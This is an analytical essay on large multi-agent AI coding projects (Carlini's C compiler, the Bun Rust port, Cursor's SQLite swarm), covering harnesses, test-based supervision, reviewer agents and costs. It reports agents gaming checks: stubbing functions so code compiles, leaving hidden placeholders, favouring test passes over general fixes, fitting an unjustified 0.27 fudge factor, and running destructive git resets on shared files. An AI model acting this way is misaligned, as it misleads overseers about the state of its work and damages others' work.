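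Carlini did part of a planner's job himself by giving some agents special roles. One merged duplicate code, because models often reimplement existing functions. Another made the compiler faster, and a third worked on the speed of the compiled programs. A fourth criticised the design from a Rust programmer's point of view and restructured the code, and a fifth maintained the documentation. The fourth comes closest to a reviewer agent, but it made the changes itself. Carlini doesn't mention any agent that had to approve another's work before it went into the shared repository.

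### Tests as the means of supervision

Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He wanted the tests to be nearly perfect, because agents work on whatever problem the tests define. If a test expects the wrong answer, an agent will change correct code until the test passes. If no test covers a feature, agents can break it without noticing. Carlini looked for good compiler test suites, wrote scripts to build open-source programs, watched for the agents' mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. Near the end, new features frequently broke existing ones, so he set up continuous integration and stricter rules to block commits that did this.

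This was human intervention, even if nobody typed into a session. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) quotes an X user who objected that an engineer had to keep redesigning tests, build CI when agents broke each other's work, and devise a workaround when all sixteen got stuck. Carlini's post supports the objection. He doesn't report how often he changed the harness, so we don't know the longest time the agents ran without his help.

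He also had to adapt the tests' output to the agents' limited context windows. A test run prints a few lines at most and writes the details to a log file. Each error goes on a single line with the word ERROR, so an agent can find it with a simple search. The harness calculates summary statistics in advance so agents don't have to.

Models are also bad at tracking time, and Carlini's agents would spend hours running tests if he let them. A default fast mode therefore runs a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent always gets the same sample, so it can tell whether its latest change broke something, but the samples differ between agents. Carlini says that the agents still cover all files this way. However, if sixteen agents each run an independent 10% sample, a given test has a 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%, chance of being left out of all of them. With 1% samples, the chance is 85%. Full coverage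 therefore requires the samples to change over time or the agents to run the whole suite occasionally.

### Sixteen agents and one bug

Compiling the Linux kernel was one giant task, so the agents no longer had a list of separate failures to divide among themselves. All sixteen ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini doesn't explain why the locks failed to prevent this. They may have been of little use when the agents had nothing else to work on.

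Carlini divided the work again using GCC, which was known to compile the kernel correctly. A C compiler translates one file at a time, and files from two compilers can be linked into one program if both compilers follow the same conventions. In the new harness, GCC compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler compiled the rest. If the kernel worked, the problem wasn't in the files the agents' compiler had handled. If it failed, GCC recompiled some of those files to narrow down the search.

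Suppose the agents' compiler compiles 200 files and gets one wrong. If each new build halves the number of suspect files, eight builds are enough to find the bad one. Agents that test different selections of files mostly find different bugs, so they can work in parallel again. A few pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding those pairs took a further search.

Carlini himself noticed that the agents were stuck and thought of this solution. A planner might also have detected the problem, but it couldn't have assigned sixteen different bugs before anyone knew which files were faulty.

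### What $20,000 bought

The agents ran for nearly 2,000 sessions and produced about 100,000 lines of code. The model took in 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, which cost just under $20,000 in total. It wrote about 1,400 tokens for every line in the finished compiler, so most of its output was reasoning, commands and code that didn't end up in the final version.

The compiler can build a bootable Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It also compiles SQLite, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom, and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. The agents had no internet access, and the compiler uses only Rust's standard library.

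The agents' compiler needs GCC to build part of Linux for x86 processors. These processors start in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux allows only 32 kilobytes for the code that runs there. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for this part, which Carlini describes as cheating. His demonstration also used GCC's assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into machine code and join the pieces, because the agents' own versions were still buggy.

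Carlini lists other limits. Even with every optimisation switched on, the compiler produces less efficient programs than GCC does with none. It can't yet replace an ordinary compiler, and its Rust code is reasonable but far below an expert's standard. He tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and bug fixes kept breaking what already worked.

Carlini, who used to look for security holes in companies' products, worries about programmers releasing code they have never personally verified. He writes that when agents work alone, it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done, which is rarely true. He doesn't say how much of the compiler he read. At 400 lines an hour, reading all 100,000 lines would take 250 hours, or about six working weeks.

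### What outsiders found

Anthropic published the code and its history. Within hours, a user reported that the "Hello world" example in the compiler's instructions didn't compile on fresh installations of two common Linux systems, because the compiler looked for some standard files in the wrong places. As with Cursor's browser, trying the published version on a clean machine would have caught the problem.

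harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026) reports one programmer's attempt to build Linux for x86 three days after the release. The compiler translated all 2,844 C files without an error, but the linker then reported more than 40,000 missing references and the build failed. This doesn't necessarily contradict Carlini. The errors came from faulty entries in the files passed to the linker. An assembler normally writes those entries, so the agents' own assembler may have been at fault, and Carlini had used GCC's.

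The programmer also used both compilers to build SQLite and ran 42 database operations. All the results were correct, but the version built with the agents' compiler took 2 hours and 6 minutes, compared with 10.3 seconds for the version built with GCC without optimisation. One query took 7,432 seconds, about 98% of the slower version's total, compared with 0.047 seconds in GCC's version.

harshanu.space blames inefficient code that makes each step about four times slower, and argues that this compounds over a billion steps. But a billion steps that each take four times as long also take four times as long in total. GCC's version can't have gone through a billion steps in 0.047 seconds anyway, so it must have used a better method. More likely, the agents' compiler made a mistake that caused SQLite to choose a very slow method that still gives the right answer. A test that looks only at the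 answer would not catch this.

Such tests do not detect some other faults. According to harshanu.space, the compiler produces an identical SQLite program whether or not the user asks for optimisation. Shape of Code found code for a standard optimisation, meant to avoid calculating the same expression twice, but the code had no effect in a few small tests.

Shape of Code mainly criticizes the compiler for accepting many programs it should reject, such as ones that declare the same variable twice in the same scope. The review attributes this to training data made up of code that compiles. Another possible explanation is that Carlini tested the compiler on valid programs such as Linux, SQLite and Doom, which a compiler that never rejects anything can still compile.

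Lattner saw signs in the code that the agents had put passing tests ahead of finding general solutions, and concluded that the compiler wouldn't do well beyond its test suite. Regehr (2026) tested this directly. John Regehr's research group makes Csmith and YARPGen, which generate random C programs to find compiler bugs. Someone had already reported that the compiler silently produced wrong results for 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs, despite its high scores on the usual test suites.

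Regehr ran YARPGen repeatedly, reduced each failing program to a few lines, and had OpenAI's coding agent Codex fix the bug. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 more YARPGen programs produced no wrong results. As a held-out test, he then ran about 200,000 programs from Csmith, which he hadn't used to find the 11 bugs, and these also exposed no bugs. For the part of C that these tools cover, Lattner's conclusion was too pessimistic, because a handful of bugs had caused the failures and fixing them didn't require a new design.

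The bugs were basic, the kind Regehr would expect from someone who hadn't read the C standard closely. One optimisation assumed that converting a number to a smaller size never changes its value. But 256 becomes 0 when the compiler cuts it to 8 bits, so a program could take the wrong branch. Regehr couldn't say whether Codex's fixes were good beyond seeming to work, because he didn't want to understand the code.

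### An existing answer to compare with

Csmith generates random programs but not their expected output, so a tester compiles each program with two compilers, runs both versions and compares the output. If the outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong. This provides an almost unlimited supply of tests without anyone having to work out the right answers by hand.

The reference compiler can be wrong too. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports more than 325 bugs from three years of testing with Csmith. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. Two compilers may also give the same result because they share a mistake.

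Regehr's new test programs give better evidence of how many bugs remain than a rerun of old ones would. *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026) describes jcc, another C compiler built by agents, and compares it with Clang on 100 Csmith programs. jcc produced wrong results for six, and later versions passed all six. But the later checks used the same 100 programs, so they confirm the repairs without showing how many other bugs remain.

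Most software projects have no such reference. The owner of the web shop, for example, has no second login system known to handle her customers correctly. A team rewriting an existing program can at least reuse its tests, as in the port of the JavaScript tool Bun, but a new product starts without any.

Even with a good reference to check against, an agent may need human help. In *Physics Is All You Need?*, Nguyen (2026) adapted Carlini's method to software that predicts how galaxies cluster, using an established program as the reference. Nguyen recorded 15 problems over 57 sessions, and the agent solved ten of them without help. But it spent 33 sessions adjusting numbers in a design that couldn't represent the physics. A general request to reconsider the design didn't help, and the agent changed course only when Nguyen named the physical effect it had left out.

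Later, the agent added a correction factor of 0.27, which brought all nine results to within 1% of the reference. Every test passed, but the factor had no basis in the theory. The agent had fitted it to one set of cosmological values, so it would have given wrong predictions for others. Nguyen's written instructions already prohibited fudge factors, but the agent treated this one as a free parameter in an existing formula and didn't identify it as a fudge factor. Nguyen set the factor to zero to see the discrepancy it masked, asked where it came from, and pointed the agent to the correct formula, which needed no correction.

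Nguyen considers compilers the exception because comparing one with GCC fully tests whether it is correct, but that holds only if someone makes all the relevant comparisons. GCC rejects a program that declares the same variable twice, so running both compilers on a few invalid programs would have exposed the missing checks in minutes. Apparently nobody at Anthropic thought to try this, or nobody acted on the result before the release.

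## The Bun port: one engineer and about 64 agents

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner had AI agents translate Bun, a program he created in the language Zig, into Rust. Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser and also bundles, tests and installs JavaScript code. It had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and more than 22 million downloads a month. The agents started on 3 May, and Sumner merged the result 11 days later. Unlike Cursor's browser and Carlini's compiler, Bun was software that people already relied on, and Sumner knew it thoroughly.

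The fullest account is *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), a post of 8 July. Sumner isn't neutral. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025 and employs him, and its coding tool Claude Code runs on Bun. For much of the port, he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. He discloses the ownership and the model at the top of the post.

### Why Sumner wanted Rust

A program leaks memory when it fails to free memory it no longer needs. It can crash or corrupt data if it uses memory after freeing it or frees it twice. Bun has to combine the automatic cleanup of a JavaScript engine with the manual cleanup of Zig, where programmers write a cleanup command at every place that needs one and sometimes forget. Rust cleans up automatically when a value goes out of use, and its compiler rejects most code that would use freed memory, though programmers can bypass those checks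 in blocks marked "unsafe".

Sumner's team had been fixing such bugs one at a time. He estimates that a rewrite by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, during which they couldn't have fixed bugs or added features. He therefore planned to stay with Zig and use stricter coding rules, but decided to first spend a week testing whether the new model could do the rewrite.

Other programmers noticed the experiment almost at once. On 5 May, Sumner told them there was a "very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely", a reply quoted in *Opinion on Bun's RIIR* (2026), a critical blog post (RIIR stands for "rewrite it in Rust"). He merged the code nine days later. He says he changed his mind when a high share of the tests passed and he saw how closely the Rust code matched the original.

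### Three hours of preparation

Before the agents wrote any code, Sumner decided that they would translate everything at once, because a gradual move would need temporary code to connect the two languages. Sumner also chose a mechanical translation, in which each Rust file would look like its Zig original even where a Rust programmer would write it differently. This made the result much easier to check, since anyone who knew a Zig file could compare the Rust version with it. The team could improve the style later.

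He then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the conclusions into a porting guide. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the guide was about 600 lines long. It banned several popular libraries as well as Rust's own functions for files and networks, because Bun has its own. Agents could rearrange code to satisfy Rust's compiler, but had to leave a marked note so that later readers wouldn't be confused.

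The agents also needed a second document, a table of lifetimes. A lifetime is how long a reference may safely point to a piece of memory. Rust's compiler needs this information, and Zig code doesn't state it. Sumner had agents read every field of every data structure, trace how the program used it and propose a lifetime. Two reviewer agents checked each proposal before the results went into the table. Another round of review checked for contradictions between the guide and the table, and Sumner read over the result himself.

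The two documents served much of the purpose of a planner, because every agent could look up the same answers in them. In the web shop example, by contrast, two workers could guess differently about what the server returns when an account is locked.

Finally, Sumner tried the procedure on three of the 1,448 Zig files before running it on the rest.

### A script in place of a planner

Sumner ran the port as about 50 dynamic workflows. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* defines a dynamic workflow as a JavaScript script that Claude writes for the task. The script runs many subagents, and the user can rerun it. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes this as Claude writing its own harness. Anthropic released the feature in late May, after the port.

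In a planner design, a model decides what to do next after every handoff, while in a dynamic workflow a script decides. The third-party guide *Dynamic Workflows (Claude Code)* explains that the script contains the loop and the branches and stores the intermediate results, and Claude receives only the final answer. A supervisor can read the script before running it and change it between runs, but the script can't respond to situations its writer didn't foresee.

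This inflexibility did little harm in the port, because each phase had a ready-made list of tasks: first the 1,448 files, then the compiler's error messages, and finally the failing tests. When something unexpected happened, Sumner had Claude edit the script.

Claude Code shows the supervisor fairly little of a workflow. Anthropic's documentation mentions a command that lists running and completed workflows, the phase each has reached and how many agents have finished. The supervisor can use this to see whether work is progressing, but not whether it is any good. For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output to look for problems.

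### One implementer, two reviewers and a fixer

Nearly every workflow repeated the same four steps.

1. An implementer translates a file, or fixes a group of errors.
2. Two reviewer agents, each with its own context window, look for reasons why the change is wrong.
3. A fixer applies their findings.
4. The workflow commits the change and takes the next task.

At the peak, about 64 agents were working at once. During the fixing of compiler errors, 16 of these loops ran in parallel, with 16 agents writing fixes, 32 reviewing them and 16 applying the reviewers' findings.

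The implementer's context is full of its own reasons for the code, so Sumner gave the reviewers separate contexts that never included that reasoning. He compares the implementer to a human author who wants to get a change merged. He writes that a reviewer received only the change and an instruction to assume the code was wrong. This can't be true of every workflow, since in the three-file trial the reviewers compared the Rust code with the Zig original and with both guides.

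One bug they caught was in the code that starts other programs. Bun receives such a program's output through a pipe and closes the pipe with libuv, a C library. After Bun asks it to close the pipe, libuv keeps the pipe's memory address until the next round of Bun's main loop, then calls a function in Bun that frees the memory.

In the Rust version, the pipe was in a `Box`, whose memory Rust frees automatically at the end of the surrounding block of code. Rust would therefore free the pipe's memory moments after Bun called libuv to close the pipe. On the next round, libuv would use the freed memory, and Bun's function would free it a second time.

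These are the errors Sumner wanted to get rid of, and Rust's automatic cleanup caused them. The code compiled because Rust's compiler can't check what a C library does with an address. A reviewer found the problem from the change alone. The fix was to call `Box::leak`, which turns off automatic cleanup for that pipe so that only Bun's function frees it. The commit title records that the fix came from a review and gives the reason, so later readers can find out why the odd-looking line is there.

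Sumner shows three such bugs out of "many". He doesn't say how many bugs the reviewers found in total, how many they missed or how often they raised false alarms, so outsiders can't estimate their accuracy. The second reviewer helps only if it catches bugs the first one misses. If each catches 70% of the bugs, 9% get past both when their misses are independent, and 30% when they always miss the same bugs. Both run on the same model, so their misses probably overlap in part. Cursor later combined several methods of review in its SQLite project.

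### Changing the process instead of the code

About two minutes after Sumner started the agents on all the files, they began undoing one another's work. One ran `git stash`, which sets aside all uncommitted changes. Another ran `git stash pop`, which restores them, and then an agent ran `git reset HEAD --hard`, which discards them. These commands are safe for someone working alone, but the agents were sharing one set of files.

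Giving every agent a separate copy would have filled the disk, and the translated files eventually had to compile together. Sumner therefore had Claude add a rule to the workflow that barred agents from using any git command except one that commits a specific file, and from running Rust's build tool or anything else slow. The work then went smoothly but too slowly, so he divided it among four worktrees, which are separate sets of working files that belong to the same repository, with sixteen agents in each.

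A later workflow's task was to get all the code to compile. Agents replaced functions that had errors with stubs, which have the right name and compile but don't do the work. Agents also wrote long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification. He says both habits stopped within a few hours.

In both cases he corrected the instructions and let the agents redo the work. A mistake in one of the 1,448 files is likely to appear in many others, so fixing only the one he sees would leave the rest uncorrected. A new rule for the reviewers applies to every file they check from then on.

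This only works for faults that somebody notices, and Sumner noticed the stubs partly because of the conspicuous comments. He and the reviewers missed at least one placeholder. An agent had changed the size of a block in Bun's list of filenames from 2,048 to 64, and commented that the number was a stand-in until a later phase. The change reduced the number of filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some users' projects exceeded the new limit.

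Some of Bun's tests start 10,000 processes or use up all the machine's network connections. Sumner writes that these needed stronger isolation than instructions could provide, so he had the operating system limit their memory and processor time. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

### From 16,000 errors to a merge

At its fastest, the translation produced about 1,300 lines a minute, but none of the code worked at first. Sumner wanted to divide the program into about 100 packages so that it would compile faster, but Rust doesn't allow two packages to depend on each other. After further workflows removed these circular dependencies, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. The agents worked through them package by package. To keep the agents from interfering with each other, the workflow ran the compiler's check only at the start and gave each agent its share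 of the errors.

The Pragmatic Engineer reports that the agents did this on their own from midnight to 11:30 a.m., while the team slept. Sumner's chart shows that they made 306 commits between 2 and 3 a.m., the peak of the night, then 16 between 5 and 6, none between 6 and 8, and five between 8 and 9. He attributes the uneven pace of the whole project to a disk he had forgotten to configure for higher speed.

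Once the code compiled, agents fixed crashes in Bun's individual commands, then fixed failing tests. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so they could run unchanged on a version of Bun written in another language. In CI, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days.

On 14 May, the full test suite passed on all six platforms: Linux, macOS and Windows, each on two kinds of processor. On one Linux system, the suite ran 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried a number of commands himself and merged the port. Earlier builds had also passed on all six platforms, but the last two before the final one had failures on every platform, which Sumner doesn't explain.

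Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, but that leaves open whether anyone edited them. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, a Dutch news report from May, mentions critics who said that some tests had been changed so that the Rust version would pass. Such a change can be legitimate. One test fed Bun a file with 25,000 nested levels and expected an error, because the Zig version ran out of space. The Rust version needed less space and read the file successfully, so it failed the test. Checking whether the other edits were equally harmless would require comparing the old and new tests, and neither Techzine nor Sumner provides that comparison.

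### What one person could read

Sumner names several things that he read or checked himself:

- the porting guide and the table of lifetimes;
- the output of the workflows, for most of the 11 days;
- the reviewers' work, to see whether they caught differences from the Zig code and enforced the guides;
- "a lot of the code", with the Zig and Rust versions side by side.

Sumner doesn't say how much "a lot" was. The change added 1,009,272 lines. At an assumed 400 lines an hour, reading them would take about 2,500 hours, or 63 working weeks. Reading twelve hours a day for 11 days, he would have covered about 5%. Someone who knows the original can skim a mechanical translation much faster, but even at five times the speed he would have read only about a quarter of the lines. No human read most of the code before the merge.

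His choice of what to read was sensible, though. An error in the porting guide could spread to hundreds of files, so an hour spent on the guide was worth more than an hour on any one file. By checking a sample of reviews, he could also learn something about the files he never opened.

One person could have read all the code inside unsafe blocks, where the compiler's memory checks don't fully apply. By July, these blocks contained about 27,000 of some 780,000 lines of Rust, which would take less than 70 hours to read at 400 lines an hour. This wouldn't find every problem, because an unsafe line can go wrong because of the code around it, but it would cover much of what the compiler can't check. Sumner doesn't mention anyone doing this.

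Sumner already understood Bun, which helped a great deal because he could compare an unfamiliar Rust file with a Zig file he knew. Willison (2026) had nothing to compare his result with when he ran a dynamic workflow of his own for more than 12 hours. From a short request that he had typed on his phone, with a mistake in it, the workflow produced what appears to be a complete implementation of the database query language SPARQL. He considers it "not remotely feasible" to review the code, and even the documentation took him a serious amount of time.

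### The cost

Before the merge, the agents used 5.9 billion tokens of new input, 72 billion tokens of cached input, which is billed at a lower price, and 690 million tokens of output. This would cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, though Sumner didn't have to pay it because he works there. That is about 16 cents per added line, compared with about 20 cents for Carlini's compiler.

The Pragmatic Engineer quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who calls the $165,000 price "an incredible deal" because no engineer on that salary could have done the work. A participant in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, a discussion on a Zig forum, objects that a traditional rewrite would have produced proper Rust code, while this money bought a mechanical copy that Bun's team must now pay to improve. Sumner had planned those improvements from the start, but the $165,000 doesn't cover them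 or the servers that ran the tests.

According to The Pragmatic Engineer, other teams can repeat this if they have a motivated engineer who knows the code, an extremely thorough test suite and money to spend on an uncertain result. It also helps to control the original project. In a November post that Willison quotes, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, discussed several Rust versions of it made by agents. The agents took about three weeks to translate curl's 185,000 lines. In that time the real project fixed about 200 bugs, and none of the copies had those fixes. Bun's team avoided this problem by making the Rust version the official one.

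### A regression that the tests missed

By July, Sumner had counted 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixed. In one test, Bun bundled the same small project 2,000 times and ended up using 6,745 megabytes of memory in the Zig version and 609 in the Rust version. He also counted 19 known regressions, things that worked before the port and broke because of it, and the team had fixed them all.

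The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the team spent almost two months after the merge looking for old bugs to fix but learned about new ones as people ran into them. Most users were still on the Zig version.

Most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. One involved an assertion, a line that checks whether something is true and stops the program if it isn't. Zig's `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program always evaluates the expression passed to it. Rust's `debug_assert!` evaluates its expression only in debug builds, which programmers use for testing. The compiler removes the entire line from the release builds that users get.

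Bun had an assertion whose expression also added a file to the list that Bun's development server uses to update a page in the browser when its code changes. The agents translated `assert` as `debug_assert!`, which release builds skip, so those builds never added the file to the list. As a result, page updates failed with an error message in some projects that use the React library, though they worked in debug builds.

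An agent or a person comparing the two versions line by line would have seen almost identical code, so the reviewers' main method was weak here. The test suite evidently didn't cover this case in a release build. Someone who knows about the difference can easily find similar mistakes by searching for `debug_assert!` and checking what is inside the parentheses.

Another regression exposed an old bug. One piece of code could write past the end of a list, and the Zig version for macOS and Linux didn't check for this. The agents copied the bug into Rust, which does check, so Bun now crashed where it could previously have corrupted memory without anyone noticing.

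### Kelley's objection

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, replied to Sumner a day later in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026). He takes Sumner to be arguing that the test suite is good enough to catch everything, and asks why, if so, the Zig version had so many bugs. He finds it absurd to expect tests that missed those bugs to be "sufficient to catch bugs in 1 million lines of unreviewed slop".

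Kelley also had a stake. Bun was one of the best-known programs written in Zig, and it had donated $60,000 a year to his foundation, but the payments stopped after Anthropic bought it. He had also criticized Bun's code for years, and his complaints include "abuse of assertions". The React regression supports that complaint, because it could only happen in code that performed necessary operations inside an assertion.

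He is right that the tests can't catch everything, as the regressions show. But the port only had to behave like the Zig version, and a suite that misses a memory leak can still show that two versions give the same results on 60,000 tests. Two agents also reviewed every line, and Sumner read some of the code himself. "Unreviewed" is accurate for most of the code if only human review counts.

AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends the port by pointing to its procedure, including the guides, the trial and the adversarial reviewers. That is a fair answer to anyone who imagines that the engineer wrote a single prompt and waited. The procedure is weaker evidence of the quality of the finished code, since a careful procedure can still leave kinds of mistakes that nobody looked for.

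One such gap was found the day after the merge, when somebody reported that the new code failed a check with Miri, a tool that detects operations whose results Rust doesn't guarantee. *Opinion on Bun's RIIR* notes that Bun's bot wrote the fix and Claude reviewed it, and takes the episode as a sign that the team didn't yet know Rust's tools well. By July, CI was running Miri on a growing part of the code.

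Kelley also disputes some of the credit that Sumner gives to Rust. Sumner attributes a speed gain of 2% to 5% to optimisation across languages, which Kelley says Zig had supported all along. Sumner partly concedes another point, writing that the program file shrank largely because the Zig code had overused one of Zig's features, and that later reductions came from separate work. They contradict each other on fuzzing (running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes), and neither offers proof. Sumner says that Bun did this around the clock before the port, while Kelley recalls Bun's team telling him that they weren't fuzzing anything.

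Sumner's strongest evidence is that the Rust version was already in wide use. Claude Code had run on it since 17 June, and he reports that it started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison checked his own copy of Claude Code in July and found the new version number and the names of 563 Rust source files. This confirms that Anthropic had shipped the port, though only Anthropic knows how often it crashed.

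Prisma, a database company, tested the Rust version of Bun outside Anthropic. Its service pauses idle programs and wakes them later. When a program woke, the Zig version of Bun treated dead database connections as live, so new queries waited forever. Sumner quotes a Prisma engineer as saying that the Rust version handled this problem and a memory leak perfectly. Prisma used the Rust version for a public test version of its service.

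### The release

At the time of the merge, Sumner was willing to commit to the Rust version but not yet to release it. He later announced Bun 1.4 for 7 July, but missed that date and several others. In August, when Bun had gone more than three months without a stable release, Piirainen collected the announcements in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*.

By then, agents were proposing changes faster than the project dealt with them. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Lockwood (2026) counted 1,277 open pull requests (proposed changes that nobody has merged or rejected) from Bun's bot on 9 July. On 27 July there were 2,475. That is an increase of about 67 a day, so a person who spent ten minutes on each would have needed 11 hours a day just to keep the number from growing. Piirainen found more than 5,000 open pull requests in total in August and quotes Sumner as saying that most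 of them now "come from Claude prompting Claude".

Lockwood concludes that the rewrite wasn't finished after 11 days and $165,000. He guesses the true cost was approaching $800,000, assuming the work continued at $10,000 a day. The assumption has no firm basis, but he is right that the work didn't end with the merge. Afterward, the team went through 11 rounds of automated security review and added new fuzzing, which led to about 15 fixes that people reviewed.

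Bun 1.4 came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. Willison (2026) remarked that the announcement played down the rewrite, which it mentions at the end of a long list of new features. In the release notes, Bun claims more than 2,900 fixed issues, up to 35% less memory use and half the processor use for Claude Code.

Little of this shows how good the port was. The notes cover everything since Bun 1.3.0, which came out well before the port, so the 2,900 issues can't be compared with the 128 bugs of July. According to the notes, memory and processor use fell mainly because of a different memory allocator and less frequent cleanup in the JavaScript engine. The notes don't include a new count of regressions.

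## Cursor's SQLite: strong planners and cheap workers

In July 2026, Cursor tested whether its harness had improved since the browser project. Lin's team had the old swarm and a rebuilt one each write a copy of SQLite in Rust, with the same models and the same amount of time. The old swarm had struggled with this task before. SQLite is a database engine, a program that stores tables of data and answers queries written in SQL.

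The team gave the agents SQLite's 835-page manual and told them to implement all of it, without access to the source code, the tests, the finished program or the internet. Lin graded the results by the share of queries the agents' database answered correctly in sqllogictest, a suite of millions of SQL queries with known answers. Nobody told Cursor's agents that this suite existed, whereas Carlini's agents could run the tests they had to pass.

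The agents had only the manual to read, but their models had probably been trained on SQLite itself. The core of the program and its original tests are in the public domain, according to SQLite's description of its testing, and companies train their models on large amounts of public code. The agents may therefore have drawn on much more than the manual. This matters less for comparing the two swarms, because both used the same models.

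The manual also settled most of the questions an owner or planner would otherwise have to decide. *Cursor Rewrites SQLite*, an outside commentary from 2026, argues that this makes the task unlike most product development, where the hard part is working out what to build. With an unclear goal, a swarm would only produce the wrong program faster. Lin partly agrees, writing that what was scarce in the experiment was "the right description of intent". SQLite's manual is a much fuller description than the shop owner's three requirements for her login, because it describes a program that people had already built, used and corrected for years.

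### Four mixes of models

The rebuilt swarm keeps the tree of planners and workers from February, and the July experiment varied which model did which job.

Cursor had already been choosing models by role in January. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm tackles one of software's hardest problems* reports that the company found GPT-5.2 a better planner than GPT-5.1-Codex, although OpenAI had trained the latter specifically for coding. By July, the aim was also to save money. Lin's team tried four mixes:

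- OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as both planner and worker;
- Grok 4.5, a cheaper model, in both roles;
- Anthropic's Opus 4.8 as planner, with Cursor's inexpensive Composer 2.5 as worker;
- Anthropic's Fable 5, which costs about twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, as planner, again with Composer 2.5 as worker.

After four hours, the new swarm scored between 73% and 85%, and the old one between 11% and 77%. The new swarm did better with every mix of models, though the old swarm's best run scored higher than the new swarm's worst, which used different models. Lin advises against reading much into the exact scores at any moment, because some agents scored low for hours while they built broad foundations and then rose suddenly, while others went deep into one area, gained points early and then levelled off.

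All the new runs later reached 100%. The old swarm also reached 100% with Fable 5 as planner, and 97% with Opus 4.8, so the final scores differ much less than those at four hours. But the old swarm's programs were much longer. With Fable 5, its program had 64,305 lines of what Lin calls engine code, compared with 9,908 for the new swarm. With Opus 4.8, it had 19,013 lines, compared with 4,645.

A supervisor reading 400 lines an hour could read the new Opus version in about 12 hours and the new Fable version in 25. The old Fable version would take 161 hours, or four working weeks, though it gives the same answers to the test queries.

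It is unclear what ended the runs. If people let them continue until the score reached 100%, they used information that a supervisor usually doesn't have. The owner of a new product has no hidden test suite to show whether the agents have finished or 20% of the answers are still wrong.

The old swarm may also have been at a disadvantage because Lin's team had developed its prompts with earlier models. Prompt wording can matter a lot. The team had wanted to use GPT-5.6 Sol instead of GPT-5.5, but in the new harness Sol went into runaway spirals that no other model produced. Lin says Sol appears more sensitive to literal and emphasised wording, and the team had no time to adapt the prompts. Some of the old harness's failures may likewise have come from the wording of its prompts rather than its design.

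### Deciding the same thing twice

The rebuilt swarm addresses several problems that Lin's team had seen when many agents worked at once. Two of them arise between planners.

In what Lin calls split-brain design, two planners with no information about each other build the same thing differently in different places. For example, a planner for storage and a planner for queries might each invent a format for a row of data. Each format can work by itself, but the program then needs more code to convert between them, and it will be unclear which one later agents should use.

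Lin's team dealt with this by instructing planners in their prompts to make design decisions themselves instead of delegating them, and to make sure that no two branches below them decide the same question. In the example, the planner above both branches would settle the row format before handing out either job. This works only if that planner foresees that both jobs will need a row format. Nothing in Lin's description suggests that the harness enforces these instructions.

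Other planners know about each other and still disagree, so they keep changing the same files back and forth. Better merging can't help, because each change is deliberate. Agents therefore record their decisions in shared design documents, and code that depends on a decision contains a compiler-checked reference to the document. If two documents contradict each other, an agent called a reconciler merges them, and the result reaches the dependent code through the references.

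A compiler can check that the reference is valid, but not that the code does what the document prescribes. The documents could still be very useful to a supervisor because they record who decided what in a few readable files, and reading a design decision takes far less time than working it out from the code. Lin presents them only as a way for agents to coordinate and doesn't mention a person reading or approving them.

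### Crowded files and untouched code

Workers are bad at resolving merge conflicts because each would have to stop and learn what the other was trying to do. A neutral agent with no task of its own now resolves the conflicts instead.

Nearly all the agents edit certain files. Each agent adds only a few lines, and no one is responsible for keeping these files small, so they grow until every comparison and merge is slow. The agents' edits to them also conflict constantly. A worker can now flag such a file, and the harness then blocks new commits to it while another agent splits it into smaller ones.

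The opposite problem is code that no agent changes. Lin thinks models have learned from existing projects, where people are involved, to leave core code alone even when it needs to change. His first swarm of equal agents also stuck to small, safe changes. The new swarm allows agents to break things on purpose.

1. An agent decides that a change to core code is worthwhile, even though the code is outside its task.
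2. It makes a small change and leaves a comment with the reason.
3. Everything that relied on the old design stops compiling.
4. Each agent that runs into one of these errors finds the comment and adapts its own part.

This is a clever use of the compiler, since the agent making the change doesn't need to know what depends on it. But it works only if the change causes a compiler error. If a function keeps its name and types but starts rounding numbers differently, the code that uses it still compiles, and no other agent sees the comment. The difference between the two kinds of assertion in Bun went unnoticed for the same reason.

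Agents also maintain what Lin calls the Field Guide, a folder of notes that belongs entirely to them. The harness puts the folder's index into every agent's context at the start, and a line limit forces the agents to choose what to keep. They are supposed to record surprises, because the model doesn't learn from one session to the next. Lin calls the early results promising but gives no measurements. A mistake in the index would reach every new agent, as an error in Sumner's porting guide would have. But the index is short, so a person could easily read it every hour.

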